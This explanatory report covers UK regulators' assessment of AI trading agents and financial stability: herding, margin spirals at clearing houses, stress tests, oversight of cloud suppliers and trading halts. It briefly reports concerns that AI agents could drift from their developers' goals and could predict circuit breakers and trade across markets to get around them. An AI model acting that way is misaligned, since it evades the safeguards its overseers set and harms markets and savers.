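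The BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report, but its project description contains no results. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the work was still under way in late November and that the FPC considered the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions limited so far.

### How far do the experiments apply to real markets?

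The experiments are better evidence about language models than about markets. Researchers can measure how similarly two models answer the same question without building a realistic market. To predict a crash, they would also need to know how firms use the answers, how much money firms put into the resulting trades and who takes the other side.

The hedge funds and trading firms that spoke to the Bank tended to build their own models, whereas the experiments used general-purpose models with written instructions. A fund that trains a model on its own data might get more varied results, while a bank that buys a general-purpose model might behave more like the agents in the experiments.

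Real markets could also be more dangerous than the simulated one. Ross and colleagues' agents faced limits on their cash and holdings, but the simulation left out the forced sales by heavily indebted funds that worry the FPC. Its market maker always offered to trade, with a fixed 0.5% gap between its buying and selling prices. In a real crisis, dealers may widen that gap or stop trading.

Real firms, however, start with different portfolios. Ross and colleagues gave their agents similar ones, and found that this similarity was the main source of shared behaviour in the simulated market once the response to mispricing was removed. The agents ran out of cash or reached their holding limits at about the same time. Real investors can also adapt, and some might profit by trading against a crowd of similar AI models.

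Hedge funds can act alike without AI. Many hedge funds that had borrowed heavily were using similar strategies in government bond markets in 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Market contacts told the Bank that funds cutting their positions had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, which means the bonds' prices fell. The Bank did not attribute this selling to AI.

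To find out whether AI makes such episodes worse, researchers would need to know which funds used it and for which decisions. They could then compare those funds' trades with those of similar funds that did not use AI, before and after adoption. Even that comparison could mislead if the funds that adopted AI first were already more alike.

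## How could AI-driven selling strain clearing houses, and what is the Bank doing about it?

If AI systems all sold at once, prices would fall and clearing houses would probably demand more margin. Firms short of cash might then have to sell still more to pay it. Clearing houses have raised margin sharply in several recent crises, but the Bank of England has not linked those increases to AI trading. In 2026 its officials began to ask whether markets need new safeguards against AI agents, but the FPC's November assessment did not propose any specific ones.

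### How a fall in prices becomes a demand for cash

A CCP sets margin largely by how much prices have been moving. The following example is a simplification and does not come from the Bank. Suppose a CCP uses this formula:

Margin = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of position

Daily volatility here means the standard deviation of daily price changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, a day's loss will exceed the margin on about one day in 100.

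A fund with a £100 million position must post £2.33 million when volatility is 1%. If volatility rises to 3%, it must post £6.99 million, so it has to find another £4.66 million even though its position hasn't grown. It must also pay for the losses it has already made, which CCPs typically collect every day. A 3% fall in the price would cost it £3 million, bringing the total it needs at short notice to more than £7 million.

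A fund without spare cash might borrow it, sell something else or cut the position. To bring its margin back down to £2.33 million while volatility is 3%, it would have to sell about £67 million of the position. Three such funds would together sell £200 million, as much as the dealers in the earlier example could absorb in a day. Their selling could push prices down and volatility up, and the CCP would then ask for still more margin. The spiral stops when buyers step in or the remaining holders have enough cash.

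A CCP can soften this by requiring more margin in calm times. If it never assumed a volatility below 2%, the fund would post £4.66 million on an ordinary day, and its margin would rise by half in the crisis instead of tripling. But trading would then cost more on ordinary days.

### Has this happened before?

Something like this may have happened in March 2020, when investors rushed to raise cash at the start of the pandemic. The Bank of England (2025) said in its annual report on infrastructure supervision that large increases in margin left some firms needing far more cash than they had expected, which may have made the cash shortage worse.

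Later episodes went better. When US tariffs shook markets in April 2025, trading volumes at UK CCPs rose to more than double the previous quarter's average. The CCPs raised margin, though by less than during the pandemic or after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Bank judged that they had not amplified the stress. The Bank of England (2026) reached a similar conclusion in its next annual report, after conflict in the Middle East pushed Brent crude from about $72 a barrel to a peak of about $118. The Bank was judging firms it supervises, but its conclusions suggest that higher margin does not have to start a spiral.

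| Step in the spiral | Has it happened? | Does the Bank link it to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms sell at the same time | Yes, including hedge funds in 2026 | Yes, as a possibility |
| Volatility rises | Yes | Yes, as a possibility |
| CCPs ask for more margin | Yes, in 2020, 2022 and 2025 | No |
| Margin calls leave firms short of cash, so they sell more | Possibly in 2020 | No |

The idea that AI trading could trigger margin calls, which then force further selling, is therefore an inference. It is reasonable because margin formulas respond to price movements whatever their cause.

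The CCPs themselves look well protected. In its 2025 stress test, the Bank generated 50,000 scenarios and examined about 1,000 of the most severe, assuming in each that the two groups of members whose failure would cost a CCP most had defaulted. Only ten scenarios used up the money CCPs had set aside in advance. In February 2025, Mills had raised the possibility of testing more scenarios like this.

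This is less reassuring about the firms that pay the margin, since a CCP can survive a crisis by demanding cash that its members struggle to find. The Bank also generated the scenarios from a statistical model of past prices. It let some of the usual relationships between prices break down, but AI traders might still move prices in ways unlike those in the data.

### Could AI set margins too low?

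CCPs might also use AI to set margin. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), economists from the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, warned that such margins could be too low just when risk is building. They reasoned that firms come to trust AI because it does well at simple, repetitive tasks, and then give it more important ones. But each crisis differs from the last, so AI trained on past data may be least reliable in a crisis, when its decisions matter most.

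They mention margin only as an example and do not model it, but the formula above shows what could go wrong. Suppose an AI model trained on calm years estimates volatility at 0.5% when it is really 1%. The fund's £2.33 million would then support a £200 million position. If volatility rose to 3% and the CCP corrected its estimate, the fund would need about £14 million of margin, twice as much as if it had held £100 million.

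Their mathematical model is about something broader, a run in which investors rush to sell or withdraw funding. Staying invested costs each investor an amount c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who get out exceeds the system's resilience. AI investors always get out when they try, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If a share μ of the investors are AI, a crisis happens whenever resilience is below this threshold:

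Crisis threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and people who try to get out succeed 60% of the time. The threshold is 0.3 with no AI investors and 0.4 if half the investors are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the second. The threshold rises because more of the investors who try to leave succeed, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to leave early.

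This result depends on the assumption that AI is better at exiting positions, which Danielsson and Uthemann did not test with market data. They also expected AI to make everyday price movements smaller and extreme ones more likely. If they are right, margins could become too low even at a CCP that did not use AI, because its formula would set lower margins when everyday price movements were smaller.

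### What do the Bank's annual reports say about AI?

The annual reports on the work of Mills's directorate do not mention AI in their passages on margin. In the Bank's survey in March and April 2025, financial market infrastructures reported substantial investment in AI and machine learning to fight payment fraud, improve cyber security and automate their services. The Bank's summary of the survey did not mention AI margin models. In its 2025 report, the Bank also said that AI and other new technologies presented challenges for supervisors as well as opportunities.

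By June 2026 the Bank was more worried, but mainly about cyber attacks. In its 2026 report, it described a "step-change" in AI's cyber abilities and told FMIs to assume that an attack would succeed, so that they would invest in recovery. It also planned to study what would happen if an FMI could not operate for several days. If an attack shut down a CCP during a selloff, traders might not know how much margin they owed or whether their trades had cleared. The Bank did not describe that combination, but AI could plausibly contribute to both the selloff and the attack.

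The Bank has also proposed making it easier for CCPs to change their margin models. It would review fewer changes in advance, complete those reviews more quickly, and check other changes afterwards. This could help a CCP fix a poor model sooner. It also means the Bank will have to decide whether a switch to AI is a big enough change to need a review first.

### Was the Bank waiting to see?

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Bank, thought the Bank was doing too little. Hall had told the committee in October 2025 that AI posed no systemic risk yet. The committee published its report on AI in financial services in January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In the report, the committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests specifically for AI-driven market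 shocks.

Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the accusation. In her letter, dated 1 April, she pointed to several years of consultations, surveys and meetings with firms. She also cited guidance on managing the risks of models, which the Bank had written partly with AI in mind, and an expert group studying how AI might spread trouble between markets faster. Insurance Journal reported that the committee published the letter on 16 April.

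The two sides were closer on stress tests than the argument suggests. Breeden agreed they were valuable and noted that Hall had discussed them in his evidence. The Bank was already working on AI scenarios for its wider stress tests and cyber exercises, and on simulations of herding, but Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test.

The Bank had clearly been studying the problem, so "wait and see" described its rules better than its research. Breeden defended the Bank's policy of applying the same rules whatever technology a firm uses, and said that it would keep under review whether AI needed "further action or guardrails". This approach is defensible while few firms let AI trade on its own, because rules written too early might target the wrong systems. But firms could adopt AI agents faster than the Bank can write and introduce new rules.

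### Which technology suppliers do regulators now oversee?

The committee had a stronger case on critical third parties. The regulators' rules for these suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it. More than a year later, the Treasury had not designated any. The committee called it "so slow" and wanted it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

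The Treasury then named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing them on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

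Oversight of these companies should make outages less likely or less damaging, but it would do little about correlated trading. Danielsson and Uthemann named Bloomberg as one of the companies that supply the same data to many financial institutions. Even if Bloomberg's service never failed, that shared data could still make its customers' AI systems more alike.

In November 2026, the FPC accepted that the regime would "only partially address" some risks from the most advanced AI, and said regulators would continue to assess the risks from AI providers (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026).

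### How the Bank's view changed during 2026

In March 2026 the FPC saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system. But it thought the risks would probably grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

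At a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Breeden said AI agents that responded alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if they drifted from the goals their developers had given them. She said regulators therefore had to ask whether the financial system could "observe and contain" what AI did, as well as whether each firm used it properly. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. But she said cyber attacks were her most immediate concern.

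Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, warned G20 finance ministers about AI at the end of August. He cited cyber risks and a market downturn if the AI investment bubble burst, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary. A fall in AI companies' shares is a different problem from AI traders selling together, because people could cause it without AI, but it could set off the same margin calls.

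Part of this happened in November, when shares in AI companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections and some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The FPC also pointed to funds in South Korea that borrow to multiply the market's daily return. A fund that promises double the return holds £200 of shares for every £100 of its investors' money. If the shares fall by 10%, it has £180 of shares and £80 of investors' money, so it must sell £20 of shares to get back to double. A simple rule is enough to make such funds sell when the market is falling. The FPC did not blame AI traders for either episode, and the effects on other markets were limited.

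At its meeting on 19 November, the FPC warned that AI agents could together destabilise markets even if each did what its owner intended, though they still appeared to be little used in the most important financial functions. It said regulators would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate.

It gave a new example involving ordinary savers. If many people's AI agents moved their money in response to the same news, deposits could leave a bank very quickly, and the authorities would have less time to act. The transfers would go through payment systems, which Mills's directorate supervises, though the FPC did not discuss the effect on those systems.

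The FPC and the infrastructure committee on which Mills sits jointly discussed cyber attacks and other operational risks from AI. According to the record, the FPC discussed AI agents in markets and payments on its own. This division is consistent with the Bank's annual reports, which treat AI mainly as an operational risk for clearing houses.

### Would stopping the market help?

In June Breeden suggested that the Bank's simulation work could explore a market-wide halt for use if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown", but she did not propose a rule. She also suggested exploring whether developers could build public policy aims into the goals they give trading agents.

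A halt could work like the circuit breakers that stock exchanges already use. For example, an exchange might stop trading for 15 minutes whenever its main share index falls by 10%. Firms could use the pause to check for faulty models and switch them off. Dealers could raise cash, and investors who thought prices had fallen too far could prepare to buy. The exchange might then reopen with an auction, which collects orders and matches as many as possible at one price. A kill switch could cut off only the faulty models, but someone would first have to identify them.

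Firms would still have to meet margin calls on their existing positions during a trading halt. If they could not sell the halted asset, they might sell something else, which would spread the fall in prices to other markets. A halt would be harder to arrange for government bonds, because investors trade many of them directly with dealers and there is no single exchange to close.

A trading halt can go badly, as one did at the London Metal Exchange. On 8 March 2022, after extreme price movements, the exchange suspended nickel trading and cancelled that day's trades. Its clearing house, which the Bank supervises, stopped clearing new nickel trades during the suspension. The Bank of England's 2025 report said the disruption damaged confidence in the market. Cancelling trades may have caused much of that damage, so a halt that left completed trades in place might do less harm. Reviews also found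 weaknesses in how the clearing house managed risk.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that trading halts have contained volatility caused by high-frequency trading, in which simple programs trade very fast, usually in one asset or a few closely related ones. They doubt that halts would work as well against AI that can predict them and trade across several markets to get around them. A known trigger could even speed up a fall in prices, because a model that predicts a halt at a 10% fall has an incentive to sell at 9%.

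They would rather have central banks promise to provide cash automatically once prices fall by a set amount. AI traders would then have no reason to bet on a deeper fall, and the cash would arrive without officials having to meet first. But models that can predict a trading halt can also predict this support. Traders might borrow more if they expected the central bank to limit their losses, and the public could end up bearing some of the cost.

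Limiting how much firms borrow avoids many of these problems. The Bank is considering this for gilt repo, in which investors borrow cash against UK government bonds. When these loans do not go through a CCP, lenders often advance the full value of the bonds, so a fund needs little money of its own. If lenders had to hold back 2%, a fund with £2 million could buy at most £100 million of bonds this way. The Bank is also considering whether more of these loans should go through CCPs. That would bring them under common margin rules but could expose more firms to sudden margin calls, so Bank staff are looking at how to make clearing less procyclical. The Bank plans to publish a timetable for the reforms in the first half of 2027.
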